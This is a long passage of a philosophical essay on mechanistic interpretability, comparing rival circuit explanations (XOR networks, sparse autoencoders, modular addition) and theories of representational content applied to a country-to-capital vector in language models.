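Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without a mistake. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that every gate's value followed from the values of the gates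 before it. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates with interchange interventions. Both fitted the network perfectly, and they found 159 ways to map them onto it.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so its parts may be less ambiguous than those of these networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found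 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But this network also had only one task, so the result is weak evidence about models with many.

Some of the variety is probably real redundancy. If two subnetworks can each compute XOR, the network may contain both, much as GPT-2 small contains backup name mover heads. Redundancy doesn't as easily explain why two interpretations fit the same neurons.

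### Two readings of the same neurons

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Call two neurons in its first hidden layer u and v, and let w be a neuron in the next layer that takes input from both. To read a neuron as a logic gate, we pick a threshold and count any activation above it as 1. For u and v, two choices of threshold work:

| Inputs | Activation of u | Activation of v | u, v with thresholds −0.003 and 0.693 | u, v with thresholds 0.321 and 0.230 | w | Output |
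|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

With thresholds of −0.003 and 0.693, u means "the inputs aren't both 1" and v means "neither input is 1". The neuron w computes "if u, then v", and the output is the opposite of w. With thresholds of 0.321 and 0.230, u and v swap meanings, and w computes "if v, then u". The algorithm is the same either way and always gives the right answer. Moving the thresholds changes what u supposedly represents without changing anything in the network.

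A third description is that both neurons show how many inputs are 1, with a higher activation for a smaller number. It explains why both pairs of thresholds work, but the search could not find this description because it allowed each neuron only two values.

An intervention can help decide between these two readings of u. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we give u the activation it has when one input is 1. If u means "the inputs aren't both 1", u still counts as 1, and the output should stay at 0. If u means "neither input is 1", u drops to 0 while v stays at 1, so w becomes 0 and the output should change to 1.

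Méloux and colleagues didn't require circuit interpretations to pass a test like this, but they did use interventions when they started from algorithms. They found 12 ways to place an algorithm in this network, and in all of them v is the neuron that distinguishes two 1s from everything else. That supports the thresholds of 0.321 and 0.230, though the comparison isn't exact because they intervened on the whole network and not on this one circuit. The interventions narrowed down the readings but didn't leave only one, because the gate for "neither input is 1" could be in u or in a third neuron of the same layer, and both placements passed every swap.

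### Lists of directions

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem, though they usually look for meaningful directions in a model's activations instead of reading single neurons. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many directions it uses at a time.

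The researcher decides how long the list is. In a longer list, one direction often splits into several more specific ones. This is called feature splitting ("features" here are directions). For example, a direction for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into directions for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a long enough list would consist of the network's real units, by asking whether the lists are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

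Short lists of directions turned out to be incomplete. In GPT-2 small, a list of 1,536 directions included one for the phrase "make sure", but a list of 768 had nothing corresponding to it. The shorter list reconstructed activations noticeably worse when that direction was active.

Long lists have the opposite fault, because they can combine features that the network encodes separately. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six directions, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square. With nine directions, it can give each combination its own and use only one. Autoencoders are trained to use few directions at a time, which favours a "blue square" direction even if the network never combines the two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first.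 It broke a direction for Einstein down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The parts often resembled directions from shorter lists. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the direction for Einstein may well represent something that its parts leave out.

Even autoencoders with lists of the same length can find quite different directions in the same data if they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests one possible reason: if a network encodes something non-linearly, different runs may approximate it with different sets of linear directions.

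Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights, to measure how much the results differed between runs. They counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of the directions came back in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Hiding some of the recurring directions hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than hiding four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions mostly responded to superficial things like fragments of words.

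The unstable directions changed from run to run but stayed in roughly the same subspace, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper and both describe every point on it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 directions were spread through a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the directions they found in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. So shared subspaces can cause the instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that they always do. In GPT-2, the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole stream's, so knowing that information lies somewhere inside it doesn't narrow down the location much.

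A direction that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a vehicle, because whether we find it depends on the random weights of a tool that isn't part of the network. The subspace is a better candidate. A direction that recurs across runs avoids this objection, but we would still have to show that the network uses it.

A plausible label doesn't show that a direction recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the directions recurred, yet automatically generated labels for them could still score highly. Recurrence is also not always the best thing to optimise. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable directions, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

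### The clock and the pizza

So far the rival explanations have concerned a single network. Two networks can also give the same answers in different ways, and the standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 10 + 3 = 1 if there are 12 hours. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do this with a clock of 59 hours. The networks learned to place each number a on a circle, at the point

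E_a = (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), where θ_a = 2πka/59

and k sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. A network typically uses several circles with different values of k.

An algorithm that earlier researchers had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, adds the two angles:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

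This requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The part in brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

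The two algorithms predict different scores for a possible answer c:

clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

A pizza network should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention weights were constant, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

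The pizza network adds correctly even though it has only a midpoint straight after attention. We therefore can't infer from a network's correct addition that it encodes the angle of the sum at that stage.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that the two networks are so different. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and studied all the neurons with the same k as one group. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

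*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after dividing the hour by 3 and by 4 together identify the hour. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such divisors, but neurons with k = 15 respond about every four numbers (59/15 ≈ 3.9), which narrows down the answer. Other groups of neurons respond at other intervals, and only the right answer fits them all.

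This is good evidence that the networks have more in common than it first seemed. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the numbers in one network and much less in the other. The networks may share an overall method and carry out only part of it in the same way. If so, whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed our description is.

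### Several mechanisms at once

Competing explanations can also all be true of the same network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models normally use several mechanisms in parallel for a single behaviour. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism puts the sum at roughly 92 while others work out its last digits, and together they give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, and another responds to the name by favouring basketball.

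No single mechanism in the addition example has to represent 95. Finding only the mechanism for the last digit would give a correct but very incomplete explanation. A model can also contain the right algorithm without relying on it much. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on syllogisms in which a circuit processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the sentences often overrode it.

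Parallel mechanisms make it risky to choose the simplest explanation when several fit. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people have to look for simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once. A language model can use that many, and training may do little to replace them with one simple rule. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity should break ties, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for involving one more node.

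### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Many researchers expect better methods to eventually find the right way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues quote some who talk of "carving neural networks at their joints". Two findings support this hope. The directions that matter most for reconstruction tend to recur across autoencoders, and far fewer recur when the network is untrained, so the recurring directions evidently reflect something the network has learned. In the dispute over modular addition, networks that seemed to have little in common turned out to be similar once researchers looked at groups of neurons.

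On this view, the two readings of u and v show only that the test was too weak. At most one of them can be right, and the claim that a part represents P is partly a prediction that the part and its label will pass better tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving anything out.

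Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that one list of directions must be the true one. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real way to divide up life. Similarly, a short list of directions may be better for controlling a model's outputs and a long one for understanding how it generalises. One direction can represent base64 text while three others represent kinds of base64 text, just as a shape can be both a rectangle and a square.

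This pluralism works well for feature splitting but less well for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description the same, and the two readings of u still predict different results for the same swap, so accepting both because both are useful would be a mistake. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as a possible parallel, but those formulations make identical predictions.

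A researcher's purpose can determine which parts of a network to describe, but once we have chosen a part, we need experiments to find out whether the network uses the information in that part. A pluralist should therefore say which decomposition a claim like "this part represents P" belongs to, and still test the claim.

A more radical doubt is whether networks divide into nameable parts at all. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions, and each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. Researchers have found many such directions, but that supports only the weaker claim that networks have some. Computer programs often contain variables, such as one that counts repetitions of a step, that have a clear role but correspond to nothing in the input or output. A network could have similar states, which nobody could label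 by looking at the texts that activate them.

Some of a network's behavior may not depend on any representation of the relevant fact. A chess program that picks a move by searching thousands of continuations has a state that records its choice, but perhaps none that represents the reason for it. This resembles the tacit knowledge that Budding describes. Longer lists of directions wouldn't solve this problem. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could keep a separate direction for every activation it was trained on.

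These doubts don't undermine a well-tested claim about a particular part, such as the type classifier in the string circuit. But they do mean that the question of what a part represents may have no good answer, even when we know exactly what the part does. They also weaken negative conclusions. For example, finding no direction for deception in a long list of directions doesn't show that the model can't deceive.

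### Comparing networks without interpreting them

A formal test can sometimes establish that two networks work in the same way before anyone knows what that way is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this by altering components outside each network's circuit, which produces variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each network. If a network is closer to its own variant s times in n rounds, the score is

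score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

which is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

The test worked well on networks whose methods were already known. These networks were built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10, using six different methods, four that sorted the list and two that counted. Pairs of networks with the same interpretation scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways scored 0.43 on average, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but comparisons between the two families scored only 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

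This could save a lot of work, because researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that matches it. But it doesn't help us choose between two readings of the same network, since two copies of the XOR network would match perfectly whichever way we read u and v. The test also needs a circuit to begin with, because the variants come from changing whatever lies outside it. Starting from another circuit that fits equally well might give a different score.

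Researchers might do better to build a network by hand for each candidate algorithm and see which of these a trained network matches. A match would give some evidence about the algorithm, but not about what its variables stand for, since the same procedure can sort prices or dates.

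## What decides which thing a component represents

It can be unclear what a single component represents, just as it can be unclear whether a sorting procedure is sorting prices or dates. Suppose a neuron represents something, by whichever standard one prefers. It is active when a text mentions cats, and it helps the model continue the text sensibly. It might represent cats, cat-shaped things, or words that often occur near "cat". These go together in ordinary text, so the neuron could have the same role in the circuit whichever of them it represents. Philosophers call this the problem of indeterminacy, and Williams and colleagues recommend philosophical theories of content to interpretability researchers who face it. The theories differ on how far the system's internal workings determine what a component represents.

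### One vector, four readings

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a feature that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in language models. The feature is a vehicle, a vector that certain layers add to the activations. The prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. Without the addition, the model would have answered "Poland". If x is the activation before the addition and o is the vector, then

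x_Poland + o → "Warsaw"

The researchers took o from this prompt and added it while the model processed other prompts. This made the model produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Adding o had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often moved the right city up the model's ranking without putting it first. So o helps the model get from countries to capitals, but not reliably.

This leaves open what o stands for. It may link a country to its capital, or it may only link one word to another. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. He also mentions Nigeria, where the largest city, Lagos, probably occurs with the country's name more often than the capital, Abuja, does. Four readings of o then give these results:

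| What o links a country, or its name, to | Poland now | Poland after the move | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actual capital | Warsaw | Kraków | Abuja |
| The city people take to be its capital | Warsaw | Warsaw | Abuja |
| The word most likely to follow "the capital of … is" | Warsaw | Warsaw | Abuja |
| The city name that most often occurs near its name | Warsaw | Warsaw | Lagos |

We can test the last reading by adding o to the activation for Nigeria. The second and third readings agree in every column. The first differs from them only when the world changes and people haven't noticed, and such a change doesn't alter the network.

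### Information and the chain behind it

Perhaps a state represents whatever it carries information about. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske defined this strictly. A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F, given r and what the receiver already knows, is 1, and would be less than 1 without r. Later accounts usually require only that

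P(s is F | r) > P(s is F)

To apply this to o, we would need a probe or a similar tool to measure what the resulting activations distinguish. We would also need records of capitals and of texts to see what those distinctions correlate with.

Activations correlate with too many things for correlation to determine what they represent. Landau and Keren recount Jerry Fodor's objection that the causal path from a dog to a brain state has many stages, including the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't determine which stage the brain state represents. The path to o is longer. Poland's government sits in Warsaw, people learn this and write it down, and training on their texts adjusts the weights. The activations carry information about every stage. If we took o to represent the stage it correlates with most strongly, that would probably be the text.

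The length of the path isn't a problem in itself. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) compares a model's dependence on text with our dependence on other people for much of what we talk about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. Williams thinks a bigger obstacle is that we often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so words don't reliably occur with the things they name.

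*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats probing results as compelling evidence that language models' internal states carry information about the world. Even if the states do carry this information, that supports only part of the case that they represent the world, because they also carry information about words.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added a learning period to his theory, so that a state comes to represent F when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates F. This helps explain how a state can misrepresent, since it can keep the function of indicating F after it stops doing so reliably. But it also makes what a state represents depend on why learning kept it, which the finished circuit alone doesn't show.

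### What the state was selected for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which a representation's content depends on a history of selection. Its best-known version comes from Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), which distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with a monkey's call, where the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The call represents the circumstance in which their response would aid survival.

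For o, the layers that add the vector are the producer, and the later layers that turn the result into scores are the consumer. Circuit research is good at finding both. Landau and Keren stress the consumers, so they consider mechanistic analysis essential to working out what language models represent and how. But identifying the consumer doesn't establish what counts as its success. A high score for "Warsaw" could count as right if Warsaw is the capital, or if "Warsaw" is the next word. Under Millikan's theory, choosing between these standards requires facts about what training reinforced.

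Karen Neander also ties content to selected functions, but to those of the mechanism that produces a state. She holds that the state represents the properties this mechanism can detect. On her account, a frog that snaps at a small dark moving thing that isn't a fly hasn't made a mistake, because its detector is working properly.

Paul Pietroski made a similar point with imaginary creatures called kimus, which like the red of the sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. Most people feel that the kimus, which can't detect snorfs, represent redness and not safety from snorfs. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives such intuitions little weight and says that if kimus are simple enough, they represent the direction free of snorfs.

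The layers that add o can detect only what reaches them through the prompt, such as the word "capital" and the example of France and Paris. Neander's approach therefore seems to favour the view that o represents something about the text, whatever training rewarded. On Millikan's approach, we can't tell what o represents until we know what training rewarded. Defenders of the two theories can therefore disagree about what o represents even when they agree about every weight and the result of every intervention.

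Any theory of this kind also has to deal with Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning produces by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no history of selection, so its states would seem to have no content. The equivalent network would be one whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained model. Its circuit would be the same, including o. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer, that Swampman has no settled content at first but gains some as it learns from feedback. The network might never gain any if nobody trained it further. Someone who finds this absurd will want a theory that relies less on history.

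### Two matching structures

Shea's theory also relies on history but puts more weight on how the system works. It begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. A state's content comes from the relation to the world that best explains how the system achieves such an outcome. The explanation has to be direct, so if one correlation helps only because it accompanies another, the second determines the content.

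This often rules out vague readings. Different cells in a frog's retina trigger tongue movements towards different places. All of them carry the information that a fly is nearby, but "a fly at this place" better explains how the frog catches it. Shea concludes that states that later processing treats differently will usually have different contents.

The explanatory relation can be a correlation, but it can also be a match between two structures. The standard example is the rat's place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other, and the rat's brain may use these connections to plan routes. In general, internal states match a structure in the world if there is a function f from states to things such that

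R(v, w) exactly when S(f(v), f(w))

where R is a relation between states and S a relation between things. For our vector, R(v, w) could mean that w − v is approximately o, and S could mean that the second thing is the capital of the first. States for Poland and Warsaw would then stand in R because Warsaw is Poland's capital.

However, we can also map the same states to words with a different function and let S be "completes the sentence about". Both matches hold at once. Matches like this are so easy to find that few theorists think one is enough for representation. They can also arise by chance, and Landau and Keren cite work by Gröger and colleagues (2026) showing that larger models offer more opportunities for this. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for it, much of the reported similarity between different models' activations disappeared, though some local similarity remained.

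Williams therefore adds two conditions, drawing on Shea. The first is that the network's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. If the colours of someone's neurons happened to match some pattern in the world, the colours wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The experiments with o are evidence of such sensitivity, but Williams has to suppose that the model works out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland", which the experiments don't establish.

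The second condition is that the match must help explain the system's success. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by luck match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch prey. A language model's match with the world could be a side effect of tracking the contexts in which words occur. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so a model that tracked only contexts would still end up with something like a map of colour.

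Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. Researchers would adjust the activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and then, in a separate test, to match the statistics of the words more closely. For instance, they could move the result of adding o to Nigeria towards Abuja in the first test and towards Lagos in the second. The change that improved performance more would show which match the model relies on. The measure of performance has to fit the model's training, so researchers would score a model trained only on prediction on whether it gives likely next words, and a model that developers have also trained to answer correctly on whether its answers are correct.

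A model trained only to predict text could still rely on facts about which cities are capitals. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first find the correct capital and then change it to a plausible mistake.

Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing experiment. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models and pushed activations along them. Pushing the state for a city away from its true location made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although the models were trained only for prediction. They also didn't test the rival adjustment, which would push activations towards the statistics of words. The result therefore shows that these directions matter, but not whether the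 (mis)match with real locations or with word statistics explains the models' performance.

Even the full experiment would mainly test the fourth reading in the table. Sentences about capitals are mostly true, so researchers would have very few usable cases where the actual capital differs from the most likely completion.

### The role of a state among other states

Ned Block's theory depends more on what happens inside the network than any of these do. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines conceptual role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes the effects the representation would have had in other circumstances, which interventions can reveal directly. The role of o includes turning the states for many different countries into states for cities, and whatever the later layers do with the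 results.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argued that what is in the head determines only part of a thought's meaning. He imagined a teenager on Earth and an exact duplicate on a distant planet, each thinking "Michael Jackson struts" about the star on their own planet. If only the star on Earth can strut, the first thought is true and the second is false, even though nothing in the teenagers' heads differs. Block called the content the thoughts share narrow content, and the content that depends on the outside world wide content. Narrow content is usually better for predicting behaviour, since both teenagers will act the same way, such as by buying concert tickets.

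Narrow content also determines what a thought refers to in each setting, so we can treat it as a function:

wide content = narrow content (setting)

Suppose developers on the two planets train identical models on identical texts, but "Warsaw" names a different city on each planet. The models have the same weights and the same o. A complete account of the circuit might give us the function, but we would still have to look outside the model to know which city o represents.

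A circuit for one task also shows only part of a role, because the states for Poland and Warsaw matter in many other tasks. And a role among words may not involve cities at all. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) accepts this and treats truth and reference as parts of the practice of using language, not as links to things outside it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that role may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning consists in how they connect sentences, but this is much less plausible for "Warsaw".

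### Whether fine-tuning changes the subject

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies the teleosemantic demand for a selection history to language models. It concludes that the vectors in a model trained only on prediction represent co-occurrence statistics. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, then shifts what they represent towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's outputs. On this view, o would begin as a link between words and might later link Poland to the city that people take to be its capital, but it would never be about the actual capital as such.

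Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it serves by doing so. In a common form of fine-tuning, people rank several answers to the same question, usually with instructions to consider truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model the function of stating facts, so that it misrepresents the world when it gets them wrong.

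*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that fine-tuning works much like the earlier training, and that models learn to predict tokens throughout. This doesn't describe learning from rankings very well, because the model no longer has to reproduce a particular text, and a true answer can earn a higher score than a common one.

It is harder to tell whether the scores depend on the facts or on what people believe about them. A rater who hasn't heard about the move to Kraków will still prefer "Warsaw". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues along these lines that a language model's selection history is connected to the world through the human raters.

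This argument may apply too widely. A pupil who learns capitals from a teacher also gets marks for agreeing with the teacher, but we don't conclude that the pupil's beliefs are about the teacher's opinions. A critic can reply that the pupil has other contact with the world and knows that a capital is a place where people live and governments meet.

Shea's demand for a direct explanation favours the ICML paper, because the raters' beliefs are a more immediate cause of the scores than the facts are. But raters make different mistakes, and the facts explain why so many of them independently prefer the same answer. The case for the facts is stronger when raters check answers instead of relying on memory, and stronger still when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot-control models whose training selects internal states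 because they help the robot act successfully. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting moves can be enough for a model's states to be about a board game, as with Othello-GPT.

All of this concerns the whole model, and fine-tuning might have left o unchanged. On either view, o would then have a new content even though nothing in the circuit had changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that o survived because it helped produce true answers, but somebody would have to check that claim about training. Developers often keep copies of a model from different stages of training, a kind of record nobody has for the evolution of frogs. They could compare these copies to see whether fine-tuning strengthened o, and whether it did so more for countries like Nigeria, where a common association competes with the right answer.

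### Is there anything to decide yet?

These theories mostly address what a state represents, assuming it represents something. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system comes to have representations at all. Wu distinguishes natural information, statistical encoding and representation. Natural information is mere correlation, as between smoke and fire. A statistical encoding, such as a vector in a language model, compresses regularities in data. A representation, in Wu's sense, stands for something, has effects that depend on what it stands for, and can be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers as failure.

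Wu objects that the main theories explain how a state comes to represent something by appealing to systems that are already organised to represent things. One of Wu's examples is Dretske's learning period, during which a state acquires the function of controlling behaviour. This can happen only in a system where states of that kind can already take on such a function. If Wu is right, asking whether o represents capitals or words may be premature, because o may be only a statistical encoding.

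The argument seems weaker for trained networks than for theories of the mind in general. Before training, a network has random weights, and we can describe how training changes them using only arithmetic. Learning here presupposes a mechanism, which need not represent anything. A teleosemanticist can say that representation begins when training has given some state a function. Wu's requirement about failure is harder for o to meet, because the training process calculates errors and the finished model does not. But the requirement is demanding, since a frog that snaps at a pellet may not register the failure either. Wu also acknowledges that weaker notions of representation are legitimate for other purposes.

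### What the circuit can settle

Many questions about o don't depend on these disputes. Researchers can test whether it leads from Nigeria to Abuja or to Lagos, and whether it works when the prompt is in Polish or describes the country without naming it. They can add a sentence to the prompt about a move to Kraków and see whether the model then relies on o, overrides it or ignores the sentence. The results would show which distinctions the network draws and acts on, and any theory of content has to be consistent with them. If o leads to Abuja and not Lagos, it would be very hard to argue that o stands for the city name that occurs most often near "Nigeria".

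A circuit also limits which interpretations of its parts can be combined. Shea discusses a brain area that judges either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, depending on the context. One state there might represent that most dots are red, or that red covers most of the area. Another might represent that the reward depends on the number of red dots, or on the area of red. The evidence doesn't show whether the states are about number or area, but the explanation works only if both are about the same one. Similarly, o should link countries to cities if the state it acts on represents Poland, but words to words if that state represents the word "Poland". A circuit with many interacting parts may rule out most combinations, even if it leaves more than one consistent set.

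The remaining questions about what a component represents depend on facts outside the finished network. A teleosemanticist needs the training history to decide whether a component represents the capital, the city people believe to be the capital, or the most likely completion. Block needs the setting to know which city "Warsaw" refers to. Finding more of the circuit's components or measuring them better won't supply these facts. The earlier proposal that a component inherits its content from an algorithm's variable also depends on outside facts, because it assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents.

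### Whether the remaining differences matter

Someone who wants only to predict and control a model may reasonably stop here, because two readings of o that agree about every input and every intervention give the same predictions. An engineer who wants the model to answer "Kraków" will change the same weights on either reading. The ICML paper makes the related point that a system can show competence about the world, at least in understanding, without having states directed at the world.

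Shea would also accept some indeterminacy. He sees no reason to expect a simple system like the frog's to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. Either description may be acceptable, or the frog may represent something definite that our words don't quite fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what language models represent may be partly or wholly alien to us. The 37% of cases in which o did nothing might be failures to represent the capital, or "capital" might be only a rough translation of what o represents.

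In practice, though, researchers test a reading on a limited set of inputs and then use it to predict the rest. If they settle on "capital" after testing only countries whose capital is also the best-known city, their prediction for Nigeria, where the capital is Abuja but the best-known city is Lagos, will differ from the one they would make using the fourth reading. This is a reason to test rival readings wherever they differ, but it doesn't give practical importance to differences that no test could reveal.

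Some differences between two readings of a component can't be tested yet but could be later. For example, researchers may want to detect lies. Williams and colleagues give the usual definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe to be true. If the researchers find a direction that separates true statements from false ones in all their examples, it may track what is true or what people generally accept as true. They can test which it tracks only on questions where they know that a popular belief is wrong. On a question that nobody can answer yet, whether to trust the detector may depend on which reading is right. In that case, it may help more to know whether developers rewarded the model for agreeing with people or for results that somebody had checked.
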